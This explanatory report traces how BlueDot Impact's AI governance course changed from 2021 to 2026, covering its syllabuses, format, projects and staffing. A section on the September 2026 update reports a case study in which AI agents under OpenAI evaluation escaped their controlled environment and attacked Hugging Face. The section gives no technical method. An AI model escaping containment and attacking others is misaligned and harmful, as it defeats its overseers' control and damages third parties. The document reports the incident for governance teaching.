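# How BlueDot Impact's AI governance course has changed, 2021 to 2026

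## The course, its organisers and its main versions

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on risks from AI and from pandemics, runs a free online course on the subject. The course is now called Frontier AI Governance, where "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It focuses on extreme risks from these systems, including AI-assisted bioterrorism, conflicts that AI makes worse, and powerful AI systems that work against human interests. The course began in November 2021 as the companion to a course on technical AI safety, and its organisers have rewritten it at least three times since.

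BlueDot Impact wants participants to go on to work in AI governance. Its current course page, *Frontier AI Governance*, invites engineers and other technical people, professionals from fields such as policy, law, national security and journalism, and people considering a move into governance work. The course does not teach corporate compliance. *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* (2026), BlueDot's post for prospective applicants, also rules out algorithmic bias in hiring and fairness metrics, and describes the aim as "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI". BlueDot was then rejecting about 75% of applicants, and it thought most of those it rejected were decent candidates who had picked the wrong course.

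### From application to certificate

BlueDot teaches in cohorts, small groups that go through the material together and meet for live discussions. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, the 2024 course page, gives the fullest description of how people joined a cohort. AI Safety Fundamentals was then the name of BlueDot's AI programme. Applicants filled in an online form and usually heard back within two weeks of the deadline. Those accepted sent in their availability, and BlueDot matched each of them to a weekly slot with about five other people.

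Participants then worked through the course in units. Each unit is a block of readings and exercises that participants do alone, usually followed by one live discussion on a video call. The 2024 timetable set aside two to three hours a week for the independent work and two for the discussion. A facilitator led the cohort through planned activities, answered questions and kept the debate constructive. Around the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact began hiring Teaching Fellows on short contracts, each to lead five to ten cohorts, partly to improve the discussions and partly to run more of them.

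Participants who completed the eight-week learning phase received a certificate. In the four-week project phase that followed, participants worked independently on their own idea or one from BlueDot's list, and met weekly for feedback with a new cohort of people doing similar projects. Those who submitted their project earned a second certificate. The current version has six units totalling 40 hours and no separate project phase.

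BlueDot Impact says that at the start of 2023 its staff had no idea whether students were finishing the readings, and they relied on patchy self-reports for attendance. Any completion rate for the earliest governance cohorts would therefore rest on poor data. By the end of that year, students were ticking off each reading on a new course platform, and a purpose-built video system logged who came to the sessions.

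Payment is optional for participants. In 2024 AI Safety Fundamentals said the course cost roughly £600 per participant, which philanthropic donors covered. Anyone can read the syllabus without applying, and student societies and workplace groups can run their own versions. Around the same time, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula.

### A companion to the alignment course

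In the summer of 2021 EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran an online seminar programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The programme, which became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals, had 168 participants. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum, which mostly covered alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. The version he published that October covered governance only in the final week of readings, which had four core texts.

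The governance track turned that week into a course. Its announcement was on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, by 29 November 2021, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it. *AI Governance Course* introduced an "AI Governance Fundamentals program" and argued that the governance of transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) had no "scalable introduction" with enough breadth, depth, context, accountability and career information. It gave thin evidence for this gap, which it introduced with the word "Anecdotally". Michael Aird, an adviser at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later gave the claim some support by calling the syllabus probably the best public reading list on AI governance, though in a testimonial that BlueDot chose for its own course page.

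The plan was for an 11-week course, with eight weeks of readings, discussions and speaker sessions and a four-week capstone project. The two parts presumably overlapped by a week. When a reader asked about a second round, the author replied that they expected to run the course at least once a year but would not commit to that before seeing how the first round went.

It is less clear who wrote the first syllabus than who wrote its alignment counterpart. The announcement is in the first person singular, but one commenter thanked "all other people who helped". In a guide to both curricula, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) credited the alignment one to Ngo but named no one for the governance one. The announcement's writer later cut most of the post as outdated and linked to newer course information. The deleted text apparently included an abbreviated curriculum, because another commenter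 had returned to the post looking for the "non-abbreviated" one and had trouble finding the link.

### BlueDot Impact and the changes of name

Co-founder Jamie Bernardi (2023), in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old Cambridge college's magazine, recalled that he began running the AI safety courses in 2021 and meant to continue his own research alongside them, but demand grew too fast. In August 2022 he founded BlueDot Impact with Will Saunter and Dewi Erwan, who had been running the AGI safety programme, using a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. In their founding announcement, BlueDot Impact's staff described themselves as the team primarily responsible for earlier rounds of two courses, one on AGI safety and one on alternative proteins. Their stated reason for setting up a new organisation was to work only on the courses. They had spent the preceding months working with education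 specialists to make the discussion sessions more engaging, and had begun to formalise how they designed a course.

The AI governance course is older than BlueDot's own chronology may suggest. BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates the organisation's expansion into AI governance to 2023, the year it first ran a governance course of its own design, but the subject had been part of the programme for more than a year by then. When BlueDot opened applications for the rewritten course in June 2023, it described its founders as members of the team behind the course's "previous iteration". BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London that year and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

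The June 2023 announcement also reported the first change of name. BlueDot had renamed its website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals, and it promised to explain why in a separate post within a week. No such post has come to light, so the reasons can only be inferred. The circumstances suggest that BlueDot wanted to reach a wider audience. It put people with policy experience first among those it hoped to help, and it described the subject as "extreme risks from AI", using the term AGI only to report the old name. That autumn Bernardi wrote that ChatGPT had brought AI safety onto the world stage sooner than he had expected, and that BlueDot was now teaching UK policymakers. A name without a specialist acronym would have suited those readers better. The Centre for Effective Altruism still listed both curricula under the old name in October 2023.

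BlueDot did publish its reasons for the second change, in which it merged the websites of AI Safety Fundamentals and its other programmes into bluedot.org. It said that running several sites had divided its technical staff, who had to copy each change from one site to the next. It added that many students were taking courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and a single site would make it clearer that the same organisation ran both. The old site was still in use in April 2025, the date of the latest update noted in BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025). The governance course had moved by 20 March 2026, when the third-party index behind Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track* stored a copy of the course page with a notice of the move at the top.

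### The versions and their dates

BlueDot keeps two superseded syllabuses online. The older, *AI Governance (2023)* (BlueDot Impact, 2023), has nine units, the last for projects. The organisers say that subject experts developed the course with input from Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine, among others. Reynolds (2023) put a participant's copy of the readings online as *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a title that fits the July-to-September schedule BlueDot had announced.

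The other archived syllabus, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)*, has eight units. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024)* (2024) has the same eight unit titles, which suggests that BlueDot extended the label when it kept the syllabus for a second year. In early 2025 BlueDot also offered a five-day edition adapted from the main curriculum. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* lists six rounds of it.

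| Version | Title at the time | Dates | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 track | AI Governance Fundamentals | Announced November 2021 | *AI Governance Course* |
| 2023 version | AI Safety Fundamentals: Governance Course | July to September 2023 | BlueDot Impact; Reynolds |
| 2024–25 version | AI Governance Course | Rounds planned for April and August 2024; last updated April 2025 | AI Safety Fundamentals; BlueDot Impact |
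| Five-day edition | AI Governance Fast-Track | 13 January to 28 February 2025 | AI Safety Fundamentals |
| 2026 version | Frontier AI Governance | In use by 20 March 2026; updated September 2026 | Longterm Wiki (for March) |

The table has a gap in late 2025. BlueDot's archive label extends the eight-unit syllabus into that year but gives no month. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), a listing on the training site of Britain's National Health Service, dates from 14 August 2025 and was revised on 22 September. It uses BlueDot's older description of the course, about standards, regulation and foreign policy. The same description heads both the 2023 syllabus and the page that BlueDot last updated in April 2025, even though the units changed completely between the two, so the listing can't show which syllabus was in use.

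By January 2026 BlueDot was taking applications for a governance course that lasted five days or five weeks, so the twelve-week format had ended by then. Most likely, the eight-unit syllabus stayed online until at least September 2025 and a shorter course replaced it over the following months. Longterm Wiki stored the page with the title Frontier AI Governance in March 2026, but the course may have been renamed earlier.

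BlueDot put the 2026 syllabus online before it was finished. An early outline, *Frontier AI Governance*, already has six units, but three topics in the fifth are tagged "[wip]", for work in progress. They cover international governance, government control over AGI, and the geopolitics of dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military uses).

### Gaps in the record

BlueDot has published fewer reviews of the governance course than of the alignment course, and its blog has little information about the latest rewrite. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), an index of posts from roughly the first half of the year, lists 28 titles. Only one is specifically about the governance course, the post advising people on whether to apply.

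The organisers also tend to edit their pages in place, and the 2021 announcement was edited the same way. In a list of courses from mid-2026, BlueDot Impact described Frontier AI Governance as a 25-hour course and recommended taking AGI Strategy, its introductory course, first. The post for applicants called AGI Strategy a prerequisite. The current page lists the course as 40 hours, and applicants need no earlier BlueDot course. BlueDot therefore lengthened the course and relaxed its entry rule within a few months, but gave no reasons on any of the three pages. The archived syllabuses don't give reasons for changes either. Comparing the 2023 and 2024–25 lists shows which units were dropped, but not whether participants had found them weak or the organisers thought they were out of date.

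## What the course teaches: the syllabus from version to version

Since 2023 the course has opened with what AI systems can do and closed with what participants might do about them. The middle has changed more. In the 2023 version, three of the nine units were on proposals and strategies for governing AI, and one was on standards and regulation. The 2024–25 version had four units on rules and institutions and one on proposals. In the 2026 version, three of the six units are on proposals and strategy.

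| Subject | 2023 version | 2024–25 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Introduction to Machine Learning | How AI Systems Work | No unit |
| Risks | Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI; Challenges in achieving AI safety | The Promise and Perils of AI | No separate unit |
| Rules, institutions and evidence | AI standards and regulations | Foundations of AI Governance; The AI Policy Toolkit; How AI is Governed Today; Governance at Frontier AI Companies | State of Play at the Frontier; Power, Windows, and Dependencies |
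| Proposals and strategy | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation; Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements; Additional proposals | Proposals to Govern AI | The Proposal Landscape; Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit; Contested Questions in AI Governance |
| The participant's next step | Career Advice; Projects | Contributing to AI Governance | Finding Your Leverage Point |

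The grouping is approximate. The 2026 unit on race conditions, for example, covers risks as well as strategy.

There is much less evidence about the syllabus before 2023. *What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, an undated reading guide, describes a curriculum of research up to 2022 that covered why governance might matter, what large-scale risks AI poses, which actors would steer the technology, and what policy tools they might use. The curriculum is probably from the 2021–22 track, although the guide uses the course's later name.

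### The 2023 version: from catastrophic risks to treaties

BlueDot Impact published its reasoning for the order of the 2023 units. Advances in machine learning could bring catastrophic risks, so participants first learned how the technology works and how it could go wrong. Standards and regulations could reduce those risks, for instance through model evaluations and security measures, but some states might not regulate. BlueDot offered two responses, each taught in its own unit with a title beginning "Closing regulatory gaps". A "cautious coalition" of countries could use export controls on hardware, information security and immigration policy to keep a lead in AI, and use that lead to reduce risks. The coalition could also bring in more countries through treaties, with ways to check compliance that protect each party's secrets.

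The required readings followed this argument closely. For BlueDot Impact's *Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation*, participants read a primer on AI chips and Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to govern AI. Remco Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* covered the competition for skilled people. The only reading on information security was optional and came in the next unit.

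The unit on *AI standards and regulations* was mostly about rules that governments and companies might adopt. Participants read *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, and Toby Shevlane's *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, which covers early regulation in the EU and China, was optional. None of the required readings was mainly about a law already in force.

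Reynolds credits BlueDot with writing seven of the roughly 35 required texts in the first seven weeks, including the introductions to safety standards, AI chips and past international agreements. Presumably the organisers could not find suitable introductions elsewhere, though they did not give this as a reason.

Ideas outside the main argument went into *Additional proposals*, which included OpenAI's Charter and Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*. BlueDot promised only a brief overview of these, "so that you know what others are discussing". The careers unit had separate guides to strategy research and to policy work in the United States, Europe and China.

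### The 2024–25 version: a survey of the field

Only the reading lists offer clues to the reasons for the next rewrite.

BlueDot kept the opening unit on technology but changed its emphasis. Two of the six original readings remained compulsory in *How AI Systems Work*. Richard Ngo's short introduction to machine learning and two videos on neural networks became optional, and BlueDot dropped an explainer on ChatGPT. The replacements included two introductions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. BlueDot probably judged that newcomers now needed to understand these models more than the mathematics of neural networks.

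BlueDot merged the two units on risk into one, *The Promise and Perils of AI*, and kept none of their ten required readings. Participants now also read about the benefits of AI. The required texts included *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a sceptical piece, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The 22 optional readings covered broader topics, including wrongful arrests based on AI, Israel's use of AI in targeting, and religious views of the future. BlueDot had been trying to reach people outside the AI safety community since 2023, and this list would have suited them better than the earlier one, which was almost entirely about catastrophe.

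Most of the new material was about governance itself. *Foundations of AI Governance* had three readings, including an overview by Allan Dafoe, whose earlier research agenda had been in the 2023 version. Another, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad*, was also required in Unit 1, perhaps because someone moved it without deleting the first entry. *The AI Policy Toolkit* introduced ways to make policy and to make society more resilient to AI risks. BlueDot's own primer on safety standards, required in 2023, became optional there.

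Company governance also got its own unit, *Governance at Frontier AI Companies*. In 2023 participants had read two OpenAI documents and an essay by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies could do. In the new unit they studied responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They also read about unusual corporate structures and whether companies' safety frameworks were strong enough.

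The required readings for *How AI is Governed Today* were mainly international surveys and a regulatory tracker. Laws and declarations, or official summaries of them, were optional, including a summary of the EU's AI Act, a fact sheet on President Biden's executive order on AI, and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The order and the declaration both came after the 2023 course, which was scheduled for July to September. BlueDot most likely added the unit because there was now much more to survey.

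To make room, BlueDot cut the unit on non-proliferation. It dropped the texts on chips and skilled migration, and left *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* as the main reading on hardware. That text was one of eight in *Proposals to Govern AI*. They ranged from "if-then commitments", which specify what a developer must do if a model reaches a given capability, to defensive acceleration, which favours technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. The course ended with *Contributing to AI Governance*, where general career guides and lists of project ideas replaced most of the country-by-country advice.

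### Small updates between rewrites

BlueDot kept changing the readings after the new units were in place. The required texts on current regulation included an article about the veto of SB 1047, California's safety bill for frontier AI models. Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) dates the veto to 29 September 2024. BlueDot had planned rounds for that April and August, so it must have added the article after the first round and probably after the second had begun.

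Two stored copies of BlueDot Impact's course podcast, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, which carried audio versions of readings, also differ. In May 2024 the first entry was *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers that sorts policy measures by the stage of an AI system's life. By July the first entry was a roadmap from a bipartisan group of US senators. The UK guide remained a required reading in the archived syllabus. The Senate roadmap is not in any of the eight archived units, so if BlueDot assigned it, they had dropped it by the last recorded update in April 2025.

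### The 2026 version: evidence, power and strategy

The 2026 syllabus has no introduction to machine learning and no unit on the basic risks. BlueDot may have left them out because it still expected applicants to have taken its AGI Strategy course. Participants instead begin with evidence about frontier AI. According to the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* as of May 2026, the first unit covered METR, which evaluates AI models; Epoch, which studies trends in AI; and system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

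BlueDot replaced almost all the readings on institutions and proposals. In March 2026, the units *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* and *The Proposal Landscape* shared no readings with the 2024–25 syllabus. The unit on power covered companies' safety policies, the prospects for US legislation, China's approach and Britain's options. The central text in the unit on proposals was *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The report compares broad plans for avoiding three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. It maps nine such plans by whether governments or private companies are in control and whether that control is centralised.

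The fourth unit covers very fast progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the fifth, participants take a position on a contested question. By May 2026, BlueDot had prepared two debates, one on whether developers should release model weights (the files needed to run a model) as capabilities grow, and the other on whether to slow frontier development. In late August, the outline in BlueDot Impact's *The Proposal Landscape* still listed the other three topics, including international governance, as work in progress. It is not known whether BlueDot completed them in the September update.

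The closing unit has changed from reading about careers to writing a plan. In BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants write down what they believe and what would change their minds, then name three to five things that need doing. They choose an action for the next 30 days, draft a six-month plan and ask others for the strongest argument against it.

### The September 2026 update

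The update added a case study from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn (2026) wrote on 1 September, in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had published two technical reports on the incident in the past week.

BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* now opens with an article by Arnold and Llerena from Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. They found it unclear whether any existing law required someone to report the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. BlueDot asks participants who had to be told and who could have acted on the information. It wants them to separate the legal authority to act from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it. This is broader than UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident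 Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a business school commentary that focused on what companies should do, such as monitoring their systems and letting employees raise concerns. The first unit also covers independent investigations of incidents and the gaps they leave.

To make room, BlueDot made *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* optional. In that essay, Miles Brundage argues that governments missed their best opportunity in 2025. BlueDot gave no reason for the change. The unit still covers the timing of legislation through Anton Leicht's analysis of US politics up to 2027.

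The unit on proposals now starts with *Radical Optionality*, which BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* describes as a strategy for people who "don't know which world" they are in. Participants then compare the nine strategic visions and read a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that analyzes the assumptions behind five US proposals. One reading from the 2024–25 version, *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, returned as optional reading.

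The changes to the fourth unit made it more sceptical of the proposals that come before it. Until late August it had two blocks of reading. BlueDot merged them without changing the total reading time, and swapped which of two essays by Michael Nielsen was required. BlueDot Impact's *Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit* had required *Which Future?* and made his essay on existential risk from superintelligence optional. In the essay that is now required, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that deep scientific understanding gives to whoever has it, whether or not anyone loses control of an AI system. If he is right, rules about who may deploy AI would leave much of the danger in place.

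BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* uses a CSET report and OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own work as evidence about the speed of AI research. BlueDot tells participants to look for places where people or computing power still limit progress, and to check how OpenAI chose the tasks it measured. Another required reading, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage the AI projects of any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. According to the unit's notes, this already roughly describes the world, but red lines are unclear and sabotage would only delay a determined state.

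These notes are the closest BlueDot has come to publishing reasons for including individual readings. They explain what a text is for, and sometimes where the notes go beyond it, but not why BlueDot removed or demoted other texts.

### One subject through three versions: international agreements

In 2023 the course had a separate unit, *Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements*, which combined technical, historical and political readings. It included Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take To Catch a Chinchilla?*, on how to verify compliance with rules about large AI training runs by monitoring computing hardware. Ben Garfinkel's survey of cryptography was relevant to how states could prove they were complying without revealing secrets. BlueDot Impact supplied case studies of earlier agreements and an introduction to basic models of international cooperation. *International Institutions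 for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, was only an optional reading in the next unit.

In the 2024–25 version, BlueDot made that paper required reading, but closed the unit built around it and placed it among eight texts on proposals. It also moved the historical case studies to the policy toolkit and dropped Shavit's and Garfinkel's papers. International agreement still mattered to other readings. The essay on theories of victory, for example, considered a moratorium on advanced AI, which would be hard to sustain if only some countries joined. When BlueDot cut *Proposals to Govern AI* to three readings for a shorter edition, it kept those on if-then commitments, computing power and defensive acceleration, and left out the paper on international institutions.

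In the 2026 version, participants compare two strategies that both depend on agreement between states. In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, they assume that coordination is possible and choose between a moratorium on frontier development (Plan S) and continued progress under verified safety conditions (Plan A). Both plans come from *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. BlueDot therefore added a treaty summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a shutdown, so that participants would also read the case for a shutdown from a supporter. Participants identify what each plan depends on most and how it could fail, and compare the conditions under which development could restart or speed up.

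Verification therefore returned to the required reading, as the first part of a plan for checking compliance. The history of earlier treaties did not return in the same way. BlueDot had still not finished one of the debates in August, which covers the more basic question of whether states would agree at all. Until it does, participants have less help judging whether either of the two international plans they choose between could get started. The reading on deterrence partly fills this gap, because it is based on the assumption that states will race.

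### Breadth against argument

Someone who finished the 2024–25 version's survey of existing law would have known roughly how the United States, the EU, China and Britain were approaching AI, and where to look up more. The required readings were mostly summaries, so this knowledge was broad and fairly shallow. It also dated quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but BlueDot's archived reading list, last updated that April, still includes the order's fact sheet.

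Participants in the 2026 version get more practice in testing proposals. In BlueDot Impact's *Governance Under Acceleration*, they take the approach they find most convincing, assume that AI progress has become too fast for institutions to keep up with, and find the first point at which the approach fails. They then redesign it and write a page on the trade-offs of their changes. These skills should stay useful longer than knowledge of current laws. They are also closer to the work of a policy researcher, who has to explain how a recommendation would operate and answer objections to it.

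A good redesign depends on knowing which institutions exist and what they can do. BlueDot asks participants to specify the authority, information and capacity their proposal needs. The second unit helps with this, and the Hugging Face case reintroduces existing law through a concrete problem. But the course has no required reading mainly about the EU's AI Act, and BlueDot acknowledges that it relies heavily on US examples. A lawyer or civil servant can fill in some of the missing background, but an engineer new to policy may argue persuasively for something that an existing regulator already does or has no power to do.

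Participants now also see more disagreement about strategy and less about whether transformative AI is near. The 2024–25 version required a sceptical article on that question, whereas *AI as Normal Technology*, which makes a much less dramatic forecast, is optional in the updated 2026 unit on proposals. BlueDot does ask participants what they would change if research sped up less than expected, but the question is part of an exercise that begins with an intelligence explosion already under way. The exercise is a demanding test of plans for people who already accept that such an explosion is possible, but those who doubt it would have found more of their own case in the earlier required reading.

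## How the course is taught: length, discussions, projects and entry requirements

The course takes about 40 hours today, compared with about 60 in 2024. BlueDot dropped the project phase, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The eight weeks of study in the 2024–25 version took 32 to 40 hours, and the six units of the current version take 36 to 42.

| Version | Pace | Published time | Total worked out from the schedule |
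|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 track | 11 weeks | 2–4 hours a week | 22–44 hours |
| 2023 version | 12 weeks | About 5 hours a week | About 60 hours |
| 2024–25 version | 12 weeks | About 5 hours a week | About 60 hours |
| Five-day edition | 5 days | About 15 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Shorter course, by January 2026 | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 hours, or "less than 30" | 20–25 hours |
| Current 2026 version | 6 days or 6 weeks | About 40 hours | 36–42 hours |

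The published figures often disagree slightly. In 2023, for example, BlueDot divided the five weekly hours into one and a half to two hours of reading, one and a half hours of discussion and a one-hour question session with an expert, but these add up to four and a half hours at most. By 2024 the weekly timetable no longer included the expert session, and participants spent longer on both preparation and discussion. BlueDot kept all its courses to around five hours a week because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs. The current part-time course takes six to seven hours a week.

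For the five-day edition, AI Safety Fundamentals asked applicants to set aside 15 hours, but each day had two hours of independent study and a 90-minute discussion, for a total of 17.5 hours. The organisers closed applications on a Thursday, sent decisions by Friday and started teaching on Monday. They said people could fit the course around a full-time job. That would be much harder with the current six-day intensive, which takes six or seven hours a day.

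The largest discrepancy is in the 25-hour figure from July 2026, when BlueDot Impact said its courses generally had two to three hours of reading for each two-hour discussion. Its course outline, already online by then, listed three hours and 40 minutes of reading for the fourth unit, plus an hour's exercise. The current page allows four to five hours of preparation per unit, which is consistent with that outline. At least part of the increase from 25 to 40 hours therefore corrected an estimate that had been too low.

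### More reading, and a smaller share of discussion

Participants in the 2023 version had much less to read. BlueDot Impact lists between 58 minutes and two hours of reading for each of the first seven units, an average of about 90 minutes. Reynolds recorded almost the same times, except for the introduction to machine learning, which is listed as 100 minutes instead of two hours. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*, a listing for people studying alone, rounded the reading time up to two hours per section, plus exercises.

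The reading in the fourth unit of the 2026 version takes almost two and a half times as long as the 2023 average. Other units may be lighter. In the last unit, BlueDot Impact tells participants to set aside one to two hours to write their plan, so they would need to spend considerable time on the career resources to reach the advertised four hours.

Live discussion has fallen from 40 to 50% of study time in 2024 to about 30% now, and from 16 hours over eight weeks to 12 hours over six units. The groups may also have grown. A cohort in 2024 had about six people, whereas BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance*, an undated course page probably from late 2025, describes a call with about eight peers. With nine people on a two-hour call, each would have about 13 minutes to speak, compared with 20 in a group of six.

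### The project phase

The sources disagree about when participants began doing projects. The 2021 announcement, *AI Governance Course*, promised a four-week capstone project. EA Cambridge's call for facilitators that December, *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*, also said the programme ended with capstones. But BlueDot Impact wrote that project sprints "didn't exist" at the start of 2023. In a later note, it called its March 2023 alignment course the first it had tried with projects, and said earlier participants had done only the learning phase.

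Both accounts could be roughly right, judging by the facilitators' terms. EA Cambridge hired them for eight weeks, which covers the readings and discussions but not a further month of projects. BlueDot later paid facilitators for four project sessions on top of the eight discussions. The organisers most likely encouraged participants in early 2022 to do a capstone but gave them few or no meetings to support it. It is unclear how many finished one.

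BlueDot Impact first organised projects on its alignment course in early 2023, and described them as "totally unstructured and not helpful". Many were about career planning. It later concluded that participants should do actual research, because skills practised on one kind of task don't transfer easily to another.

That summer's governance course gave the projects more structure. Participants chose a track for weeks nine to twelve, and the field-building track that Reynolds recorded had its own readings. Its first week had 45 minutes of reading, including a history of how public health became a field, and its second had an hour on the past and future of AI. Participants could use the four weeks to work out their own views or to produce writing samples for job applications. BlueDot considered the projects much better than those from the spring and published several.

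In 2024 participants showed their finished projects to the rest of the course. According to the 2024 course page, also titled *AI Governance Course*, the best earlier projects had put people in touch with policy teams in national governments or had directly influenced policy. The claim is hard to assess because the page includes no names of projects or policies.

From June 2024, BlueDot kept alignment course participants in one cohort throughout. It had previously moved them into new cohorts for the project phase so that people with similar topics could help each other. According to BlueDot, the move confused participants, separated them from people they had met weekly for two months and created a lot of administrative work. The governance course page also promised new cohorts for projects, but it is not known whether BlueDot changed that too.

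The organisers were still directing people to the 12-week course in early 2025, but the shorter course that followed it had no project phase. BlueDot has not explained why. It had begun to offer some of the same practice as the project phase separately. AI Safety Fundamentals' five-day *Writing Intensive* began on 3 March 2025, the Monday after the last five-day governance round. By July 2026 BlueDot Impact had a 30-hour project course in technical AI safety, with weekly mentoring from an expert, but no equivalent for governance participants.

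Participants now do shorter pieces of work throughout the course. BlueDot Impact's outline includes a briefing exercise in the first unit, a mapping exercise in the second, an argument with oneself in the third, a redesign exercise in the fourth and debates in the fifth. Participants finish the course by writing a personal plan, in which they list their skills, contacts and financial constraints, say how they would spend a $1 million grant, and name three people they should talk to.

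Under this arrangement everyone writes regularly, including people who would never have started a month-long project. But an hour's exercise is weaker evidence of ability to show an employer than a longer project. The personal plan also resembles the career-planning projects that BlueDot gave up in 2023, and by BlueDot's own argument about skill transfer, planning research is a poor substitute for doing it. The redesign exercise is closer to doing research. Graduates who want to try a longer project can look into BlueDot's grants after the course, though they would be working without a cohort.

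### Who can join

In 2023 BlueDot aimed the course at people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds, and students or others early in their careers. It planned to group participants by how much they already knew about policy. The 2024 course page replaced the early-career group with policy researchers. In both years the organisers expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of their descriptions.

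In 2024, the formal requirements for applicants were five free hours a week, a webcam, a reliable internet connection and enough English to take part in a debate. Applicants did not need to know how to program.

AI Safety Fundamentals set stricter requirements for the five-day edition. Applicants had to have completed its Intro to Transformative AI course or something equivalent, and were expected to know how governments work. It warned that anyone unsure how a bill becomes a law might be better off elsewhere. The edition was partly for policy professionals who suddenly had to answer questions about AI, and there was no time in a week to teach the basics. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend all five discussions and complete the required study.

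The entry requirements have since loosened, tightened and loosened again. The course page from around late 2025 listed no prerequisite and invited people outside its target groups to apply, with the line "We bet on drive and ambition, not CVs". BlueDot had added its AGI Strategy rule by mid-2026 and later dropped it. It now says only that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help.

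In practice that familiarity is probably essential, since the syllabus no longer has introductory units. BlueDot's free two-hour course, The Future of AI, could provide a little of it. Someone who takes the 25-hour AGI Strategy course instead will spend about 65 hours on that and the governance course, slightly more than the earlier 12-week course and its project took.

### From volunteers' rates to contracted staff

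EA Cambridge offered facilitators £800 for the round that began in January 2022. At the four hours a week it expected, that came to £25 an hour. It wanted people who already knew at least half of the readings, but they needed no experience of leading discussions, since the organisers provided training and a weekly guide with prompts. (The same call for facilitators identifies who designed the first governance syllabus: organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with extreme risks, working with Richard Ngo.)

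By the time of the 12-week course, facilitating had become more demanding. In *Why facilitate?*, AI Safety Fundamentals asked for previous work in a relevant area, such as public policy or machine learning research, and added two weeks of training before the course. Facilitators received £80 for each learning or training session and £60 for each icebreaker or project session, or £1,180 for taking one group through the whole course. Based on reports from earlier facilitators, the organisers estimated that this came to £27 to £40 an hour, which assumes two to three hours of work a week per group. But they also told applicants to expect five hours of work a week during the learning phase, which would make it £16 an hour.

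Most facilitators led one or two cohorts. In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact offered 16-week contracts for the role of *AI Governance Teaching Fellow*. Each Fellow could lead up to ten cohorts of six to eight students, or up to 80 people in total. Fellows would also offer one-to-one calls and help the course designer improve the syllabus and session plans.

BlueDot said, without publishing figures, that people who led several cohorts tended to run better sessions, give more useful feedback on the curriculum and do more to help participants afterwards. Selection may explain part of this, because good facilitators are more likely to volunteer for extra groups and organisers are more likely to choose them. Still, someone who runs the same session eight times in a week has more chances to notice which activities fail, and BlueDot gave Fellows a direct way to get them changed.

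For the round starting in January 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance* made relevant work experience compulsory. Candidates also had to lead a practice session in which the interviewers played the participants. Fellows had more work and more influence over the course than ordinary facilitators, but earned the same per session. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety* also sought Fellows to host daily discussions on the five-day courses. BlueDot Impact now says that a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance leads each cohort, so Fellows, who at first worked alongside ordinary facilitators, have apparently replaced them.

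### How much the discussions add

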